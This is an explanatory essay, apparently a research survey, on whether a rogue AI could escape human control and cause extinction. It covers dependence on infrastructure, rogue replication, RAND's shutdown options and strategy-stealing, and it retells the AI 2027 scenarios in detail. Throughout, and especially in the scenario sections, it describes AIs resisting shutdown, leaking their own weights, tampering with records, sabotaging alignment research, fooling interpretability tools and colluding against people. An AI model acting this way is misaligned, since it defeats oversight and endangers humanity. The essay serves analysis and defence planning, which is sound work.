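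The RAND researchers showed that the existing nuclear arsenal would probably leave survivors, and that extinction by any of their three routes would take deliberate, sustained effort in a world where people could still notice and resist. The Observatory argues that if an AI had control that nobody could ever take back, humanity's numbers and dispersal would no longer protect people. That seems right, but it leaves open whether an AI could gain such control. The RAND research doesn't settle this either, because it covered ways of killing people rather than ways of ruling them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

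### Who would keep the power on?

An AI that killed everyone would still need electricity and working chips. A writer at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, makes this point in response to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. Power stations need crews and spare parts. The specialised chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step depends on a handful of companies scattered across the world, and their engineers have never written down much of what they know. An AI that killed these people early would destroy the system that kept it running.

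This argument gives the AI a reason to hold back but doesn't prevent it from acting. An AI that didn't care about its own future might go ahead anyway. The AI Impacts writer replies that an AI without long-term goals would have much less reason to seek power, but concedes that some people do commit murder-suicide. An AI could also be wrong about its ability to run a power grid.

It is also unclear how long an AI would depend on people. A commenter on the post complained that it ignored obvious ways for the AI to reduce this dependence. The AI could stockpile parts, shut down most of the grid in an orderly way and keep a few sites running on solar panels or hydroelectric dams. If it also inherited all the world's AI chips, ran a tenth of them at a time and stored the rest, the supply would last 50 to 70 years instead of five to seven, provided the stored chips didn't deteriorate.

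Some people in online debates take this reasoning to an extreme. They imagine a single human-level AI on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, scavenging parts from a dead civilisation until it can build more of everything. Sceptics answer that the robots would wear out long before they could make a new chip, and that with only two of them, one accident could end the project. An accident would matter much less with a thousand robots, but an AI that wanted to survive would still be taking an enormous gamble by killing everyone before it could manage without them.

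The most serious reply to the dependence argument is therefore that an AI could wait until it no longer needs people. If it expects to need them less every year, it has a reason to behave well for now, and the danger is only postponed. But waiting is risky for the AI, because its developer may discover its intentions or replace it with a newer model, and other AIs may become more powerful.

The AI could instead keep people working for it. The AI Impacts writer doubts that an AI could persuade or enslave all the workers it needs, because there are so many of them in so many countries. But they wouldn't all have to know they were working for an AI. An engineer at a power station may keep coming to work as long as she is paid, without asking who ultimately controls the company. Karnofsky's escaped AIs, which pay people to rent servers for them, rely on the same indifference. However, an AI that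 needs millions of workers can't kill them, so this route leads to disempowerment long before extinction.

### What robots would change

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could survive and grow indefinitely without people. It would have to mine its own raw materials, make its own chips, and build and repair its own power stations and robots. The dependence argument would not apply to such a population, which she thinks is plausible within five to ten years.

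In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to a fragile object, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own small injuries. Lee also points to delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier. They worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they are still far from common.

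Durability makes a large difference to the numbers. Cotra asks whether one could extrapolate from a steady trend in production once the robots were good enough. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. But how many are working at any one time is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts:

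10 million a year × 10 years = 100 million

10 million a year × 1/52 of a year ≈ 190,000

The same factories could sustain a robot workforce larger than that of most countries if each robot lasted ten years, but only one the size of a small city's if each failed for good after a week. Lee's doubts about repairs are therefore also a reason to doubt Cotra's date.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how easily AIs could acquire the knowledge of human workers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again. Cotra expects AIs to have learned much of this knowledge already, because companies will profit from training them to do the work, and she expects cleverer AIs to work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might bypass humanoid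 robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doubts that it could do so quickly.

Partial automation would matter long before an AI could manage without people. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what it told them, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra thinks a few thousand such people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, since somebody would have to be nearby at every mine and telephone pole where a robot got stuck, and he doubts that people would accept the arrangement.

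Automation also weakens one of the better points in the AI Impacts post. The post argues that a cautious AI would have to practise running power grids and chip factories before it killed anyone, and that people would notice such practice more easily than a lie about its goals. But if Cotra is right about the profits, companies will ask AIs to run these things. The AI would then practise openly, at its owners' expense, and there would be nothing suspicious to detect.

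Capable robots would also give a rogue AI much of the physical control that the RAND study requires. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving an attacker, which could be a hostile state or a rogue AI. In one of its scenarios, hijacked drones and vehicles attack the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the emergency services. Repairs would be slow because robots would have taken over much of the maintenance and too few people would still know how to do it. Vermeer and colleagues recommend favouring specialised robots, since a machine that can do only one job is less useful to a hijacker.

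### Does it matter who uses the technology?

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the debate about rogue AI misses the deeper danger. He thinks a superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever used it, and that this power could be catastrophic in human hands too. He doesn't deny that a superintelligence could escape human control.

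He begins by arguing that a deep understanding of nature leads to both useful and dangerous inventions, as quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Future discoveries may include what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Bostrom calls this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but a superintelligence might quickly find one that would have taken people centuries to discover, or that they would never have discovered.

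If such a recipe exists, much of the RAND team's list no longer matters. A person could supply the intent to cause extinction. Leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about. An attacker willing to die also wouldn't need power stations afterwards.

Nielsen concludes that making AIs obedient would not make the world safe, because some of the people they obeyed would want terrible things. Developers could train their AIs to refuse dangerous requests, but he expects armies, criminals and rival developers to build versions that don't refuse. He also thinks that some alignment research has increased the danger, because training chatbots on human feedback made them polite enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT helped set off the race to build more powerful systems.

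He thinks the best reply is that societies have usually coped with new technologies by fixing problems as they arose, and that they would have powerful AIs to help them. He accepts that this will work for a while but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in what individuals can do. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and considered himself an expert on explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

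The RAND study offers some evidence against a recipe for ruin among existing technologies. The only scenario that RAND considered a true extinction threat would take hundreds of millions of tonnes of industrial chemicals, which would be expensive and difficult. The study offers no evidence about technologies that nobody has invented yet. Even so, Vermeer's advice in Scientific American fits Nielsen's argument well. He rejects a halt to AI development and recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help against attacks by either machines or people.

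## Could people or other AIs stop it once it had spread?

Measures of that kind would limit the harm a rogue AI could do, but to get rid of the AI itself, people would have to switch off the computers it was running on or use other AIs against it. Their chances of success depend on how much an AI can still do once it has lost its developer's hardware.

### What a hidden copy could do

A model is easy to copy. If its weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, the file is one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection that carries a billion bits a second can send it in a little over two hours.

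Running the model at a useful speed takes expensive hardware, because the computer has to read all or a large part of the weights for every word it produces. Data centres keep the weights in the fast memory of specialised chips, and this model would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A home computer could leave the file on its disk, but at five gigabytes a second, reading it once would take 200 seconds. At one reading per word, a 500-word message would take more than a day. Many models use only part of their weights for each word and would run faster, though still far more slowly than in a data centre.

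A copy hiding on ordinary machines would therefore be either very slow or a cut-down, less capable version of the original. It would need good chips to be both clever and fast, and a lot of them to work on many things at once. Such chips are scarce and use a lot of electricity, and their owners may notice if someone else is using them.

An escaped AI would find it even harder to improve itself, because training takes much more computation. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* gives another reason to doubt that it would try. To pass its goals on to a successor, it would have to solve the alignment problem itself, in secret. If it thought that too risky, it might flee without building a successor. It would then stay about as capable as when it escaped, while its former developer's models improved, as long as the developer was still allowed to work on them.

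These limits constrain an AI near human level more than a superintelligence. Programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less hardware, and nobody knows how small a very capable model could become. In the Washington exercise, the players who concluded they had lost assumed that a few computers could hold an AI clever enough to recover.

### Could it spread by itself?

Karnofsky's escaped AIs earn money to rent servers for more copies of themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, calls this rogue replication. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR's Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue copies. That doesn't mean such a population will appear, because a rogue AI may still grow too slowly to matter, especially if other AIs compete with it for the same customers and chips.

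The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on the tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves. Success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But the institute cautions that success in these controlled settings does not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, where companies check their customers and defenders react.

An AI might not have to leave its developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. Such agents would have good hardware from the start, but the developer could switch it off.

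Once copies have spread beyond the developer, people have to find nearly all of them. If there are 1,000 copies and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, they will miss ten on average. Their chance of finding every copy is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Dispersal would protect the AI much as it protects people in RAND's extinction study. But ten surviving copies are not yet a catastrophe, because they would still have to rebuild, and people could make that difficult by tracking the world's advanced chips. Shutting the AI down would then be a police operation that goes on for years.

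### RAND's technical options

Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and Vox points out that stopping a rogue one might require shutting down large parts of the internet. RAND's Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three possible ways to stop such an AI. He assumes that it has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He considers only methods that the United States might use on its own, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

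| Option | Intended effect | Collateral damage | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics and power supply that the AI needs | Widespread loss of electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI spreads more slowly and its copies lose contact | Serious harm to finance, industry, public safety and the armed forces | Very hard to do, and would contain the AI without destroying it |
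| Releasing AI tools against it | The tools use up the AI's computing power or delete its copies | Probably less than the other two, but the tools could themselves get out of control | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

A nuclear explosion at high altitude sends out a pulse that creates a voltage in wires and other conductors. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, it would put 500 volts through a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The strongest fields also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, and a more powerful bomb hardly helps. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, the United States would need:

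(150,000,000 km² × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

High-altitude nuclear explosions, set off to disable the AI's computers with an electromagnetic pulse, would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover. Nobody could know beforehand how much damage they would do, because the only realistic test is to set one off. Vermeer thinks the power grid might suffer more than the computers. People could then lose the electricity and communications they needed for the fight, while the AI recovered from backups. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. If the authorities knew where the AI was, they could cut the power to the data centres running it and spare everyone else.

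Shutting down the internet is hard because its engineers designed it to survive failures. One approach Vermeer considers is for the United States to try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but many of them are in other countries. He considers it more feasible to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

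The remaining approach is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the most important ones would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would carry some of the rest. If a shutdown worked, people would have to hunt down the surviving copies without the internet.

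The tools in Vermeer's last option would be narrow AIs with little or no autonomy. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would multiply across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed, much as an invasive pest eats the food of a native species. Ideally they would have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it against them. A "hunter/killer AI" would instead look for copies of the rogue and delete them. Its makers could give it whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue that had to gather computing power one device at a time. However, Vermeer doubts that a hunter under tight human control could beat an opponent without such limits, and loosening the controls might only create a second rogue.

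He suggests trying the tools first, then the internet shutdown, with the nuclear explosions as a last resort. The tools come first because a hunter that spreads through the internet can't reach much once the internet is off. Even so, he concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans in advance. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, which simulated a meeting of senior US officials during an attack by rogue AI agents, also wanted capabilities and a response plan ready before a crisis.

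Vermeer's paper is good evidence that no single government has a quick way to stop a rogue AI, but weaker evidence that the world couldn't stop one, because he deliberately left out local measures and anything that requires lengthy coordination between countries. If the countries with the most data centres had agreed beforehand to cut power to particular sites, doing so could cause much less damage than any of his three options and might achieve more, though they would still need to know where the AI was.

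### Could loyal AIs copy its strategy?

The hunter's advantage in computing power suggests a more general defence. If AIs that do what people want hold most of the world's resources, perhaps a rogue one can't catch up. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) describes the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence". By this he means things such as money or computers that their owner can later use for many purposes.

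The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, and since an extra move never hurts in these games, both players would win. That is impossible, so the second player can't have one.

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. The loyal AIs are about as capable as the rogue and differ from it mainly in their goals.
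2. Whatever the rogue does to gain influence, such as starting businesses or designing better chips, the loyal AIs can do too.
3. A group that uses the same methods as its rival grows at the same rate.
4. So if the loyal AIs start with most of the resources, they keep most of the influence.

A small head start for a rogue AI does little harm as long as the loyal AIs can copy whatever produced it. Suppose the loyal AIs have 97 units of computing power and the rogue has 3. If both double their holdings every year, the rogue's share stays at 3 per cent. If the rogue discovers how to triple its holdings every year while the loyal AIs keep doubling theirs, its share grows to 19 per cent after five years and 64 per cent after ten. But if the loyal AIs learn the same method after one year, the rogue's share rises only to 4.4 per cent and stays there.

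Christiano explained in the comments that he meant the assumption as a premise for an argument about AI, without claiming that it was true. He accepted that researchers needed another name for the goal of making it true.

### When copying fails

Attacking may be easier than defending, because the defenders have to guard every target and the rogue needs only an unguarded one. Suppose the rogue needs one unit of computing power to attack a target and the defenders need a tenth of a unit to guard one. With 97 units, they can guard 970 targets. If there are 5,000 hospitals, power stations and water plants to protect, the rogue can choose among the other 4,030. Copying its strategy wouldn't help the defenders, because they don't want to attack hospitals. This is clearest with a pathogen, since nobody gains by releasing a second one after the rogue has released the first. People are also much easier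 to kill than software. Christiano's fallback for a very destructive contest is that loyal AIs might store human minds on computers until it was over, but nobody can do that today, and many people would not regard it as survival.

A rogue AI may also accept risks that people won't. In the original proof, one player's gain is always the other's loss, but a war can ruin both sides. Suppose a war would have a 60 per cent chance of ending in victory for the loyal side, a 10 per cent chance of victory for the rogue, and a 30 per cent chance of ruin for everyone. If people fight, they can expect 60 per cent of the future on average. If they give the rogue 30 per cent to avoid the war, they keep 70 per cent, and the rogue gets three times what it could expect from fighting. People who dread ruin will concede even more, and they can't easily threaten war in return, because ruin would destroy what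 they are trying to protect.

The loyal AIs may also be supervised too closely to keep up. If they have to ask a person before every important step, and the person takes ten minutes to answer, they can make only six such decisions an hour. In a contest over computer networks, a rogue may make thousands. Wei Dai, who debated the assumption with Christiano in the comments on his post, argues that the conflict goes deeper, because an AI that respects people's mistakes about their long-term interests will lose ground to one that exploits them. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

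Christiano replied that the AI's owner could ask it to acquire influence and make sure the owner stayed in control of it, rather than give it specific instructions such as "start a car company". The AI would then choose which resources to acquire, and its makers would train it to imitate an even more capable AI system that knew which ones mattered. Dai thought Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses, a narrow one to show that his AIs were safe and a broad one to show that they could compete. Christiano said he had meant what people would prefer on reflection. That makes the proposal more consistent, but people would have to trust an AI whose reasons for acquiring power they may not understand.

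Some apparently loyal AIs might also join the rogue. If models with 40 of the 97 units shared its goals, the loyal side would have 57 units against 43. Such defections are most likely if the models have a common origin. Their owners might find out only when they tried to use them against the rogue.

Christiano worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. In a later talk, Carlsmith adds that good values might lose in the very long run even if people had solved alignment. An AI that wants growth for its own sake can put all its resources into growing, while one that cares about beauty or preventing suffering has to use some of its resources for those ends. Christiano expects an unaligned AI to gain only a one-time advantage from caring more about the distant future. Dai answered that even one such loss might deprive people of much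 of the future's potential value.

These objections leave the argument strongest for slow economic competition, where the side with more computers can watch its rival, learn from it and outgrow it. They weaken it most for a short, violent contest, where a weak rogue AI would also have the best reason to fight.

### When superhuman AIs compete

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a contest of this kind month by month. It makes two main changes to the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Two American rivals are only a month behind the leading company, OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

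Agent-4 is superhuman at AI research and hacking. It expects its makers to discover that it is misaligned, but it treats copying itself out of the company as a last resort, because it would have little computing power, no excuse if caught, and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. At the Chinese company DeepCent it meets Deep-1, another misaligned AI, and the two agree to work together. They have no reason to break the agreement, because neither can take power alone.

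Researchers' suspicions about Agent-4 then leak to the press. The US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the rival company Elaris Labs, to check each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is loyal and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the President decides to shut Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not misaligned. DeepCent soon freezes its copies too, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights elsewhere.

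Agent-4 next needs hardware, so it releases its weights to the public and writes to political leaders in dozens of countries, offering to save them from American domination if they run it in their national data centres. Washington threatens sanctions against any country that accepts, and offers a share of 15 per cent of America's AI computing power to those that refuse and allow inspections. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, use Agent-4 anyway. Some put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles, and it secretly gains access to the military software of others. It also helps terrorists begin making viruses.

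Even then, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. They can't wait for better odds, because the United States has moved most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris and Elara-3 is about to overtake them. They hope for a world war. An Iranian drone swarm strikes an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten nuclear retaliation if American AI development continues. But the United States responds with only a limited strike on Iran.

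The two AIs then contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone if Deep-2 gets half of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 agrees, and the White House accepts because it sees no better option. The public learns only of an arms control treaty, under which governments switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months. A new AI, Consensus-1, later enforces both the treaty and the secret deal. Humanity survives and settles part of space but permanently loses the rest.

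The ending is a more extreme version of the bargaining example above. The AIs have a one-in-ten chance of victory but get three-quarters of what is at stake, because they are willing to risk destruction to win and the people opposing them are not.

The rogue AI never wins alone. It needs help first from another AI and then from a dozen governments, and its lack of hardware explains most of what it does. To the extent that Elara-3 prevails, it does so because people back it with the larger share of the world's computing power. This supports Christiano's argument, but the scenario's author thinks that with more time the misaligned AIs would have exploited whichever kinds of attack were hardest to defend against and eventually taken over.

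Several assumptions favour the human side. At least one company builds a loyal superhuman AI, which the author admits to finding more likely than the rest of the AI Futures Project does. The government is fairly competent, no AI gains control of nuclear weapons, and inspectors can recognise Agent-4 when it runs in someone else's data centre. Engineers have also developed ways to check what computers are doing before the treaty requires them. Without a loyal AI, nothing would outgrow Agent-4, and neither side would have much reason to keep the deal if inspection were unreliable.

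Other assumptions favour the rogue AI. AI improves extremely fast, and Agent-4 is very good at persuading people. The author chose the branch in which the treaty holds partly because it was easier to model, and thinks a branch in which the treaty collapses into world war is also plausible. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. A reader doubted an earlier step, in which a faulty AI causes four deaths in a hospital, which help turn the public and the government against unsafe AI. He guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths.

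### The defenders' dilemma

Switching off every AI to stop a rogue one would also switch off any that might have helped people find it. Developers would stop improving their models, so the rogue AI's hidden copy would no longer fall behind. People could instead keep other AIs running as defenders, but those AIs would need enough freedom and access to be useful, and they may then act without consulting people. In the scenario, the loyal AI, Elara-3, negotiated the division of the universe before it told the White House.

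Which mistake is worse depends on how far people can trust the defenders. Let *r* be the chance that the rogue eventually wins if people switch everything off. Let *q* be the chance that the defenders are untrustworthy too and take over themselves, and let *f* be the chance that trustworthy defenders lose. Keeping the defenders is safer if

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f* < *r*

If the rogue has a 30 per cent chance (*r*) of beating people who have no AIs, and a 10 per cent chance of beating trustworthy AI defenders, people should keep the defenders running only if the chance that they are untrustworthy (*q*) is below about 22 per cent. Nobody can measure these numbers in a crisis, but the formula shows which way new information should change the decision. If one model has gone rogue, *q* rises for models trained in the same way. If the rogue is an old model on a few weak machines, *r* is small and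 a general shutdown looks better. If it is far more capable than any person and already has a lot of hardware, it may be worth the risk to run even defenders that people don't fully trust.

People also have intermediate options. They could switch off the suspect model and its relatives but keep AIs from other developers, and officials in crisis exercises have asked for targeted shutdowns like this. They could also use defenders that only search for intruders and have no control over weapons or money. But Vermeer's worry about the hunter applies here too, since the safer people make a defender, the less likely it is to win.

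It may also be unclear when the emergency is over. If a rogue copy might still be hiding somewhere, someone can always argue that the defenders need more computing power and authority in case it returns. People could then lose control to the AIs that were supposed to protect them, even if none of those AIs went rogue.

People would need fewer powerful defenders if a rogue AI had less to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses whether people could protect computer networks and essential services well enough to stop even a superintelligence from doing harm. If that were possible, it would also protect them from a dictator or a company with an obedient superintelligence, and even publicly available models would no longer threaten humanity's existence. But the owners of power grids, hospitals and laboratories would have to do much of this work before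 an AI escaped, and many of them struggle to keep out human hackers.

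## What happens in AI 2027 and in the exercises based on it?

The owners of hospitals and power grids would need time to do that work, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the best-known account of how little time they might have. It appeared in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds AIs that become more capable than their makers. In one ending an AI kills everyone, and in the other a small committee controls a superintelligence. The group has also turned the story into a tabletop exercise, in which one player acts as the AI and the players can make different choices from the characters in the story.

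### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

OpenBrain builds AIs that speed up AI research, uses each one to build the next, and keeps the strongest for itself. In January 2027 its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, break into other servers and copy itself, though nobody knows how it would fare after the first few weeks. Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights the following month. By spring the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Research moves only about four times as fast, because programming isn't the only bottleneck.

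Agent-3 also stops thinking in text that people can read. Earlier models had to write down their reasoning in words. A word fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, while the lists of numbers that a network uses internally can carry more than a thousand times as much. Agent-3 passes these numbers directly back to itself, which lets it reason for longer but prevents its makers from following its reasoning.

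Agent-4 arrives in September. Even one copy is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed, so each does nearly a year of work in a week. It is also misaligned. OpenBrain wants its models to follow the rules and principles in a document called the Spec, but the training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. Outside a few subjects where answers are easy to check, the scoring can't distinguish honest claims from claims that look honest. After training, Agent-4 has a drive to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects.

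Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design its successor as long as it seems loyal. Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to itself.

Two clues expose Agent-4. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4 for the company, adds random noise to some copies of Agent-4 and finds that they get better at certain alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, but if a copy is using part of its ability to sabotage its own work, the noise can disrupt the sabotage and improve the work. Probes that measure activity inside the network also suggest that some copies are thinking about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to.

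Neither clue is proof, since the probes often raise false alarms and AI systems behave oddly for many reasons. The safety researchers write a memo. They want to suspend Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and have it design a weaker system that people can understand. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, their Chinese rival, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress summons OpenBrain's executives, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House creates an Oversight Committee of government officials and company managers. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

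Its choice depends on how much of a lead people would give up for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, once asked about a hundred people a similar question, about 40 per cent of whom worked at leading AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was that a company that had fully automated its AI research would be three months ahead of its rivals and would give up one of those months to be more careful. A show of hands at a talk is a poor survey, but the answer is close to the more hopeful ending, where caution at first sets OpenBrain back by about a month.

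### Two votes apart

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so only two members have to change sides to reverse the decision. In the race ending, the majority votes to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that cause the warning signs to disappear, and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously.

Agent-4 has to solve the alignment problem for itself before it can build a loyal successor. OpenBrain has about ten people with real experience of that problem, while Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. It can do most of the work openly, because research into making an AI loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research into making one loyal to OpenBrain.

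The result is Agent-5, which is better at office politics than any group of people. It prevents any evidence that would alarm the committee from appearing. It builds a tool for reading AIs' thoughts that passes every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

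In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US armed forces that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. The two AIs have already agreed to support each other against humans. A year later they negotiate an end to the arms race, and both countries replace them with a joint AI, Consensus-1. Officially it serves both nations, but it has inherited the goals of the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

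In the slowdown ending, the committee leaves Agent-4 running for a while but locks the memory that its copies share. The copies must then message each other in English, which weaker AIs can read. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The versions still agree on the simplest lie, that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but their stories contradict each other when the experts press for details. The experts conclude that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's thoughts, and has hidden the discovery so that it can use it to make the next AI loyal to Agent-4.

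OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which has to think in plain English. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is also misaligned, but people can read its thinking, so it can't plot much unnoticed. The President uses emergency powers to close the rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. According to the summary in *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026), a committee from the company and the government comes to control a superintelligence and life becomes wonderful in almost every way, though the committee could use loyal AIs to stay in power like dictators. Qubit calls both endings bleak.

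The interrogation is relevant to what counts as a single AI. Hundreds of thousands of copies behave like one opponent while they share a memory. Once OpenBrain separates them, they still have the same goals but can't keep their accounts consistent.

### How much power people hand over

In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI gets its power at almost every step from people who think they are making a sensible decision. This ending is often the first example people think of when they imagine an AI destroying humanity.

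| Date | What people let the AI do |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and protects its networks from hackers |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 gets more freedom to run power plants and data centres, develop products, lobby the government, do weapons research and attack Chinese networks |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders |
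| 2028 | Agent-5 enters the armed forces and plans new industrial zones, telling workers what to do through their phones and smart glasses |
| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces the AIs of both countries, and governments open more zones around the world |
| Early 2030 | Consensus-1 gets permission to build where people live |

AI Futures Project assumes that people could still fight back fairly late in the story. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people would probably still be able to shut it down, so it prefers to work through the existing political system. That month is probably the last in which people have a realistic chance of controlling their future. The main changes afterwards are in how much they depend on the AI and how much industry it runs.

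The industry also explains how Consensus-1 can overcome the main obstacle to extinction in RAND's study, which is that some people would always be out of reach. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. If output then doubled every year, they would make about 30 million more by mid-2030. With that many robots and a disease that nobody notices until it is too late, an attacker could plausibly hunt down the people the disease missed. It could also keep its power stations running afterwards.

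People give the AI an army, factories and land, though nobody knowingly helps it to kill people, and a Chinese AI with somewhat different goals also helps it. It therefore isn't a lone rogue in the strict sense. The scenario is an argument about what one company's AIs could do from a position of trust, and much less about what a copy could do after escaping to a few rented servers. In August 2027, a small group of American officials draws up a plan for dealing with a rogue AI, because the intelligence agencies fear that one might escape and ally itself with a foreign enemy. They agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but Agent-4 never gives them a reason to use it.

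### What the forecast claims, and how it has held up

AI Futures Project calls its own forecasting task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. It considers the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because that part mostly extends existing trends. It thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story. It compares forecasting events from October 2027, when the story's AIs are better than the best humans in most fields, to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

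The group also says the story should be more hopeful if the first AIs to automate AI research still think mostly in honest, readable English, because people will notice misalignment much more easily. The group does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. It wrote the race ending first, as its best guess, and then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point.

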